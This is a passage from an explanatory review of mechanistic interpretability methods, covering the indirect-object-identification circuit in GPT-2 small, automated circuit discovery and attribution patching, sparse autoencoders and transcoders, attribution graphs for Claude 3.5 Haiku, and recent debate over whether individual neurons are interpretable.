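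The three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers took the residual stream from early in the network, at the position of a name, and passed it through each head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers.

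Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. They found four, and patching all four paths together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The same search, repeated on the values of those four heads and then on the keys of the heads behind them, led back to the early layers. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

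| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | last token → "Mary" | Copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | last token → "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name |
| S-inhibition | 4 | last token → second "John" | Keeps the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" → first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" → token after first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
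| Previous token | 2 | token after first "John" → first "John" | Supplies the induction heads |
| Backup name mover | 8 | varies | Copies names when the name movers are missing |

(The S stands for "subject", which is John.)

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid, its position, or both. To find out which, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. They swapped "Mary" and the first "John" in some prompts, which reversed the position signal, and changed which name was repeated in others.

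| Name signal | Logit difference, original position | Logit difference, reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.54, compared with 1.78 for reversing the name. The heads therefore seem to send mostly a pointer to the first "John" rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model encodes this pointer.

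The researchers also used this explanation to predict when the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so an extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The prediction was correct, but Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

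The circuit contains no MLPs. Removing any one of them from the model, except the first, did little harm, but removing all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. MLPs evidently do something essential to the task that the circuit doesn't describe.

### Backup heads and a re-run in 2026

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads, which had contributed little before, were now writing the correct name. The researchers picked the eight with the largest effects that did not already belong to another class, and called them backup name movers. After the ablation, the negative name movers also worked less strongly against the correct name, and one began to help it.

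This compensation, known as self-repair, can make an important component look useless when it is ablated. Path patching to the logits avoids the problem by holding the other heads at their original values, so they can't respond to the missing output. The two methods can disagree about the same head without either being wrong, because path patching measures what the head contributed in the original run, while ablation measures how well the model performs without it.

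Wang and colleagues suspect, though they did not test it, that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards models that can work without them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated parts of the study in 2026. In a sweep over all heads, they found that the same three name movers were the most helpful and the same two negative name movers were the most harmful. The name movers again attended mainly to the correct name, with average attention of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.46, and again passed the copying test, with scores of 96% to 100%.

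The role of the S-inhibition heads was less clear. Patching their paths to the name movers' queries lowered the logit difference for heads 9.9 and 10.0, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the original and corrupted prompts, but raised it by 4.9% for head 9.6. The original explanation therefore held for only two of the three name movers, and the re-run does not explain the exception.

Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with their averages slightly improved the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520. Backup heads are a plausible explanation for why the model appeared not to need the name movers, but the re-run did not test it. Researchers could test this by measuring whether the backup heads' direct effects grow after the ablation, or by ablating both groups together.

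### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the output of every head outside the circuit $C$ is replaced by its average over the prompts with three unrelated names, and let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference for the full model $M$.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the full model:

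$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

The 26-head circuit's logit difference falls 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, a gap of 13%, so the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference. Without the two negative name movers, the circuit reaches 4.07. This is better performance than the model's, but it doesn't make the circuit more faithful, because it overshoots the model by 0.51.

The trouble with using this criterion alone is that a circuit can omit half of what the model relies on and still pass. A smaller circuit, with no backup or negative heads and only the clearest members of the other classes, has a gap of just 0.1. Completeness is meant to catch such cases. It requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are missing from both:

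$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every subset } K \text{ of } C$$

If $K$ is the three name movers, the model still does well because it has backups, but the smaller circuit has none and fails. The 26-head circuit passed this test for each class of heads and for randomly chosen subsets. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues also searched for the worst cases one head at a time. They found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, about as bad as the smaller circuit's result on the same search. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

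Minimality requires every head $v$ to make a difference in at least some situation:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some subset } K$$

The subset $K$ is needed because a head with a backup may look useless while the backup is present. For example, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24 without any S-inhibition heads and 0.92 if head 7.9 is put back, which gives that head a score of 0.68. Every head scored at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but some backup heads barely reached that.

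Heads are a coarse unit, because one head may send useful information along one path and irrelevant information along another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to test any set of paths at once. The researchers fed the original text through the paths identified as important in an explanation and an unrelated text through all the others, then measured how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changed.

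They tried this on the standard explanation of induction heads, the best-known mechanism in the field, in a tiny two-layer model without MLPs. When a text contains A followed by B and then A again, a first-layer head has marked B as coming after A, and the induction head uses that mark to find B and copy it. This explanation scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing and 100% is a perfect match on every example. Adding paths through first-layer heads that read the current token raised the score to 48.6%, which still left out more than half of the behavior.

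### Why exhaustive patching is expensive

Every patch needs its own run of the model. Testing GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time is easy, but a circuit also includes the connections between components, called edges, and the model has 32,923 of these by the usual count. About 28,500 of them run from one head to the query, key or value of a later head, and the number of these head-to-head edges grows with the square of the number of heads. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads would have about 39 million. Each test also has to cover many prompts, and testing edges separately misses any that matter only in combination.

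### Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC)

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, which automates the patching that Wang and colleagues did by hand. It starts with the whole network and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one by one and replaces what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it so far and $e$ is the edge, ACDC deletes the edge permanently when

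$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \parallel H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \parallel H) < \tau$$

The search removes the edge if doing so moves the predictions away from the full model's by less than a threshold $\tau$, which the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Because ACDC never restores an edge, the order of the tests can affect which circuit it finds. In the earlier example, the answer is correct if either A or B is active. If ACDC tests A first, the answer stays correct without it, so ACDC deletes A. B is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The final circuit includes only whichever of the two ACDC tests second.

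On the IOI task, one run found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It took eight minutes on an A100 processor, using a simplified graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The nine heads did not include the negative name movers, which were recovered only at a much lower threshold, along with many heads outside the published circuit. No threshold recovered the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference, which makes sense because deleting a head that works against the right answer improves the score.

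The best-known result is for prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which were among the 262 in the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, so it recovered about a quarter of that circuit.

A single run also depends on a well-chosen threshold, so the researchers compared methods over the whole range of thresholds. They used the AUC, which here is roughly the chance that a method ranks an edge from the handmade circuit above an edge outside it. They compared ACDC with adapted versions of two older methods. Subnetwork probing trains a mask over the components by gradient descent, and HISP ranks components by a gradient-based score.

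| Task | Metric | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Later year | KL divergence | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Later year | Probability difference | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Python docstrings | KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Python docstrings | Logit difference | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

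ACDC is best on all three tasks with the KL divergence, but changing the metric can make it worse than guessing. The 68-edge result came from the metric with an AUC of 0.46, so it is weak evidence of how ACDC does at other thresholds.

The choice of replacement value also matters. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the true circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zero. When it used activations from other inputs instead, its AUC was 0.68 on one transformer and 0.20 on the other.

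Nobody knows the true circuit for the three language tasks in the table, and circuits traced by hand can be wrong. The docstring circuit originally lacked a head that its discoverers later added and that ACDC also found. ACDC returns only a list of edges, so working out what a head does, such as copying names or marking repeated tokens, still takes experiments like those of Wang and colleagues.

### Attribution patching

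Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from a gradient instead of running each one. The gradient of a metric $m$ gives the rate at which $m$ changes as an activation $a$ changes slightly. Multiplying it by the full difference between the two runs gives an estimate of the patch's effect:

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{target}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{target run}}$$

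The researcher gets all the activations from one run of each prompt and all the gradients from one backward pass, so the amount of computation no longer depends on how many components they want to test.

The estimate is exact only if the metric changes at a constant rate between the two activations. For example, if $m = \max(0, a - 3)$, the metric stays at 0 until $a$ exceeds 3.

| Target value | Source value | Gradient at target | Estimated change | True change |
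|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −4 | −2 |

In the first row, the method misses the effect completely, and in the second, its estimate is twice the actual effect. A similar problem rules out the metric that suits ACDC best, the KL divergence from the target run's own prediction. This divergence is zero before any patch and can never be lower, so its gradient at that point is zero and every component gets a score of zero.

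Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the approximation to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, ranks the edges by the size of the result and keeps the top $k$. On the three language tasks, EAP matched the handmade circuits better than ACDC on two and worse on one. (Syed and colleagues write that ACDC's cost grows exponentially with the number of components. In fact it tests each edge once, so the number of tests grows roughly with the square.)

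The result is surprising because EAP saves compute by estimating the effects of patches that ACDC actually carries out, and its estimates are inaccurate. In the small docstring model, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overstated them by a factor of about two. But EAP only needs to rank the edges, and inaccurate scores can still put them in roughly the right order. EAP's circuits and the handmade ones may also tend to include the same conspicuous edges. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on the docstring task.

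### Integrated gradients and newer search methods

The usual remedy for zero gradients is EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a 2024 method by Hanna and colleagues. According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), it accumulates gradients along a path between the corrupted and the original input. If $x$ stands for the prompt's embeddings, $a_u$ for the sender's output and $z_v$ for the receiver's input, the score with $n$ steps is

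$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a_u^{\text{source}} - a_u^{\text{target}})^\top\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_v}\right|_{x_{\text{target}} + \frac{k}{n}(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{target}})}$$

In the example above, the gradient is 0 over half the distance from 1 to 5 and 1 over the other half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 4 gives the correct change of 2. In a real network, EAP-IG blends the inputs rather than each activation separately, so its scores for single edges are still approximations. It also needs a backward pass for every step.

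*CircuitKIT* (2026) compares the two methods on the IOI task in Llama-3.2-1B. One score comes from a patching test, and the other from running the circuit alone with everything else set to zero.

| Units | Method | Patching score | Circuit-alone score | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP | 0.96 | 0.22 | 82 s |
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.35 | 140 s |
| Neurons | EAP | 0.89 | −0.35 | 77 s |
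| Neurons | EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.24 | 147 s |

EAP-IG is better in every comparison and takes less than twice as long. The perfect patching scores are less impressive than they look, because these circuits keep 371 of the model's 528 heads and MLPs (70%), which doesn't narrow the explanation down much. Even with that many units, the circuit does poorly on its own, though zero ablation probably accounts for some of that.

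Several newer methods keep the gradient-based scores but choose edges differently. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recalculate the scores on resampled sets of prompts to find edges that score consistently, and reserve a share of the circuit for edges with strong positive scores. They also use integer linear programming to choose the edges jointly instead of greedily. They report more faithful circuits than earlier methods produced on several tasks and models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead tries to improve the scores with a second-order correction that accounts for how the gradient varies as the activation changes.

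These results don't give a single ranking, because a method's score depends on the task, the metric, the type of ablation and the size of the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) controls for more of these factors than most comparisons do. It gives EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of subnetwork probing the same 100 prompts and at most 30 minutes per run, matches the sizes of the circuits, and scores them on prompts not used in the search. EAP-IG is a reasonable choice for a first pass on a new task, since it takes little more compute than EAP and can use the KL divergence. The researcher can then check the edges it selects with real patches, and a small circuit leaves far fewer edges to check than the full model has.

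## Sparse features and attribution graphs

A circuit made of attention heads and MLPs shows where a computation happens, but these parts are too large to show what the model is computing. One MLP has thousands of neurons and contributes to nearly every prediction. Single neurons are smaller, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection. Much of the field therefore trained a second network to find better units, called features.

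### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
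| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The reading for a concept is the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction, with negative results set to zero. When only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and 0 for B and C, which is correct. When A and B are present together, their readings both fall to 0.5, so the arrangement works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because neuron 1 has the same activation for B as for C.

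Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other possible causes of polysemanticity. In one, the model has enough neurons, but the directions that represent concepts don't line up with individual neurons. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet both neurons respond to both concepts.

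### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. (Training must also limit the length of the directions, or the network could lower the penalty by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the directions to match.)

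The loss does not require a feature to match a human concept. Researchers label the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. The loss can also favor features narrower than the concept a researcher cares about. Suppose "red" and "triangle" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature for red triangles can rebuild the same vector with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Researchers use the term "feature splitting" for the breakup of a general feature into narrower ones.

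To test what a feature does, a researcher can change its activation from $f_i$ to a chosen value $f'_i$. This is feature steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction $d_i$ to the activation:

$$h' = h + (f'_i - f_i)\, d_i$$

In 2024, Anthropic researchers greatly increased the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

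Sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing circuits. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain, each of their features is typically a combination of a great many neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. The effect of a feature before an MLP on a feature after it therefore depends on everything else in the input. They turned to transcoders instead. A transcoder receives the MLP's input $x$ and has to reproduce the MLP's output:

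$$L = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives, while a transcoder reconstructs the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each transcoder feature reads from one fixed direction and writes to another, so the direct connection between two features has a fixed strength.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $f^{k}$ for the features that read at layer $k$, this cross-layer transcoder reconstructs the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

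$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} f^{k}$$

The team trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A Haiku transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### Building an attribution graph

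An attribution graph shows how features contributed to one output token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues begin by replacing every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction. Running this replacement model by itself is not accurate enough, because errors in one layer feed into the next. For the 18-layer model, it chose the same top token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (The researchers had selected prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.)

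They therefore tie the replacement to a single run of the original model. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalization divisors at their values in that run, and add an error term wherever the reconstruction differs from the real MLP output. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would correct the output of even a useless transcoder.

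Once these parts are frozen, the effect of one feature on another is linear. If source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths from it to target feature $t$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

For example, an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 give an edge of 2. A feature's input is the sum of the edges into it, and the feature becomes active if that sum exceeds its threshold. Edges can also start from the prompt's tokens or from error terms, and they can end at the output logits. An error term has no incoming edges, so tracing stops there.

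Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove nodes with little influence on the output. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other node, over paths of all lengths, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Ameisen and colleagues show how much is lost by pruning one graph about an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of important nodes' input that comes from parts the graph includes rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

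| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The last step is to group similar features into supernodes. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so a claim about "the feature for 'during'" has to refer to a group. They made these groups by hand because no automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed. Different researchers could therefore draw different diagrams from the same graph.

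Cross-layer features make the graphs shorter but can hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced this chain to features in layer 1. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

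### Testing the graph in the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its edges are only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, Ameisen and colleagues change a group of features in that model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They often multiply the activations by −1, which is a stronger change than setting them to zero. Cross-layer features write to several layers, so they apply the change over a chosen range of layers and let the model compute normally after that.

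The results for "36+59=" in Haiku show how far such a test can go. The graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the size features hardly changed, but the answer went from 95 to 98, which ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The results fit the split into two kinds of path, but not a precise explanation of what happens on the last-digit path.

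Over many pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. The researchers also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. The tests in the case studies are easier to pass than these broader ones because they usually change several features at once, check only whether the effect has the expected sign, and use whichever range of layers gives the largest effect.

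The researchers also keep attention patterns fixed during the tests, so the tests can't reveal what the graph misses about attention. In one example, Haiku was asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Anthropic has since developed a way to include attention in the graphs. Graphs can also be incomplete for other reasons. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

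Graphs also show only active features by default, although a response may depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names normally suppress them. To find the suppressed features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

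The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Haiku. In its best-known example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" activated a group of Texas features, and "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the two groups activated features that promote "Austin". "Dallas" also had a weaker, direct connection to the "Austin" features.

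To test the route through Texas, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and inserted features recorded on similar prompts. The model answered "Sacramento" with California features and "Atlanta" with Georgia features. The swap also worked for places that aren't states, such as China, which gave "Beijing". Some of these swaps needed a larger change, which the researchers suggest is because the features fit less naturally into a computation about a U.S. state.

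These results are good evidence that Haiku uses its representation of the state, because the inserted features didn't specify a capital and the model still had to find the right one. They don't show how much the direct route contributed to the original answer. A single prompt also can't give a success rate, but the Jacobian lens swaps described earlier worked on more than half of a larger set of two-step questions.

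### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also studied the carrot couplet that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used with Opus 4.6. To rhyme with "grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line, rather than only when Haiku reached the end of that line. These features influenced the final word and some words leading up to it.

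When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both the "rabbit" and "habit" features and inserted "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The preceding words had to fit the new ending, so the feature did more than raise the probability of the final token. Steering at other positions in the line had little effect on the final word, which supports the idea that the model selects the ending at the line break.

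In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. This measures how often the model can follow an inserted plan, rather than how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder had no feature for some of the planned words or because the model doesn't always plan.

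"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show what the method can find when it works well, not what a researcher should expect on a new prompt.

### Results in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the Haiku experiments because Anthropic doesn't release its weights, but they can apply the method to open models. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma, and Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* repeats the procedure on a small example. (Goodfire is a company that specializes in interpretability.)

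The most direct follow-up on planning is *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the study counts a model as planning only if it represents a word before writing it and that representation causally affects the word. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On simple tasks, planning increased with model size. In one example of planning, a feature for "accountant" led a model to write "an" instead of "a" before the word. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The basic mechanism therefore seems to exist outside Claude, but the more striking planning in the carrot poem may depend on the model.

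*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives a possible example of planning in Gemma-2-2B. After the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", the model wrote "Fork", and many features for rivers and streams were active although the prompt never mentions water. The model then continued with "of the Flathead River". The paper suggests that the features reflect planning, but "North Fork" is a common kind of river name, so they could have helped to choose "Fork" without any plan for the words after it. A researcher could test this by suppressing the river features and checking whether the model still writes "Fork" but continues differently. The example is also highly selected, because the researchers picked only two from 1,000 graphs after an automatic filter.

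*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2025 paper from the research organization Transluce, traces questions about capitals, similar to the Dallas one, through ordinary MLP neurons instead of learned features. It identifies small groups of neurons that represent steps such as going from a city to its state, and shows that steering them changes the model's answer. *ADAG* (2026) uses the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and repeats its analyses on Qwen3 32B. If the same intermediate step can be found in neurons, the evidence for two-step recall doesn't depend on the transcoder, but the case for needing a transcoder is weaker.

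### Comparisons with simple probes

If sparse autoencoder features match the concepts a model uses, they should help detect those concepts. The standard alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 datasets. They focused on conditions where features might have an advantage, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. The features sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

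Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in 2025 when it tried to detect harmful requests. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on types of jailbreak that were not in its training data. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features were clearly worse on those types. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in its research.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, extended the comparison to steering. Prompting worked best for steering, and simple methods such as subtracting average activations worked best for detecting concepts. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, cites AxBench for the claim that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines, and links this to a broader criticism that advanced interpretability methods often add little to plain data analysis.

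*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) replies that these studies test the wrong use. Someone who already has a concept and labeled examples should train a probe. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. This defense is reasonable and fits the negative results. But it gives up a claim that had made the method attractive, that the learned features are the model's own units and should therefore be good for many purposes.

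The objection applies less to attribution graphs, because a probe for "Texas" would not show how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The value of these graphs depends more on whether their features predict the effects of interventions than on how well the features classify text. The negative results still matter, because if features miss part of a concept in a classification task, a graph built from similar features may miss it too.

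### Cammarata's case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 15, 2026), Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. He had helped establish the view he was rejecting. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found an image-model circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and that circuit introduced the idea of superposition. He now says that nothing later in the network reads the car-dog combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

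Cammarata also reinterprets a famous neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he describes it as a V-shape detector that also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He attributes most other neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains related uses during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The first and last uses would seem unrelated to someone who hadn't seen the middle one.

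Cammarata's strongest experiment concerns the image model InceptionV1. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained the model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is evidence against the idea that the original model was unreadable because it had too few neurons, but it doesn't show that language models avoid superposition.

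For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model multiplies two numbers that it computes from the input $x$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

(SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU.) The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so each neuron has two poles, which may respond to different things. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

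The percentages depend on how weak an activation the auditor includes. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could count as one topic or several. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by strong activations, but he says the samples were small. He regards any single score as a rough guide.

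The new audit's 90% is not directly comparable with older figures. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. That project scored automatically written explanations by how well they predicted a neuron's activations. The new audit uses a different model, better tools and a different standard.

A second audit removes one of these differences. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Most of the increase must therefore come from better tools, a looser standard or both, rather than from the newer model. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

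Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the neurons that supposedly have a single meaning still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall picture. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a full understanding, since its effect may depend on which other neurons are active.

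### Testing descriptions of neurons

A stricter test is whether a description predicts what a neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical follow-up from November. They first ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers on each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations, although a small average increase in loss could hide larger damage on particular tasks.

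The researchers had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire strongly in a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, because a description such as "Colorado" rules out most random passages even if the neuron also responds to something else. A harder test replaced strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more modest claim than the title of Cammarata's essay.

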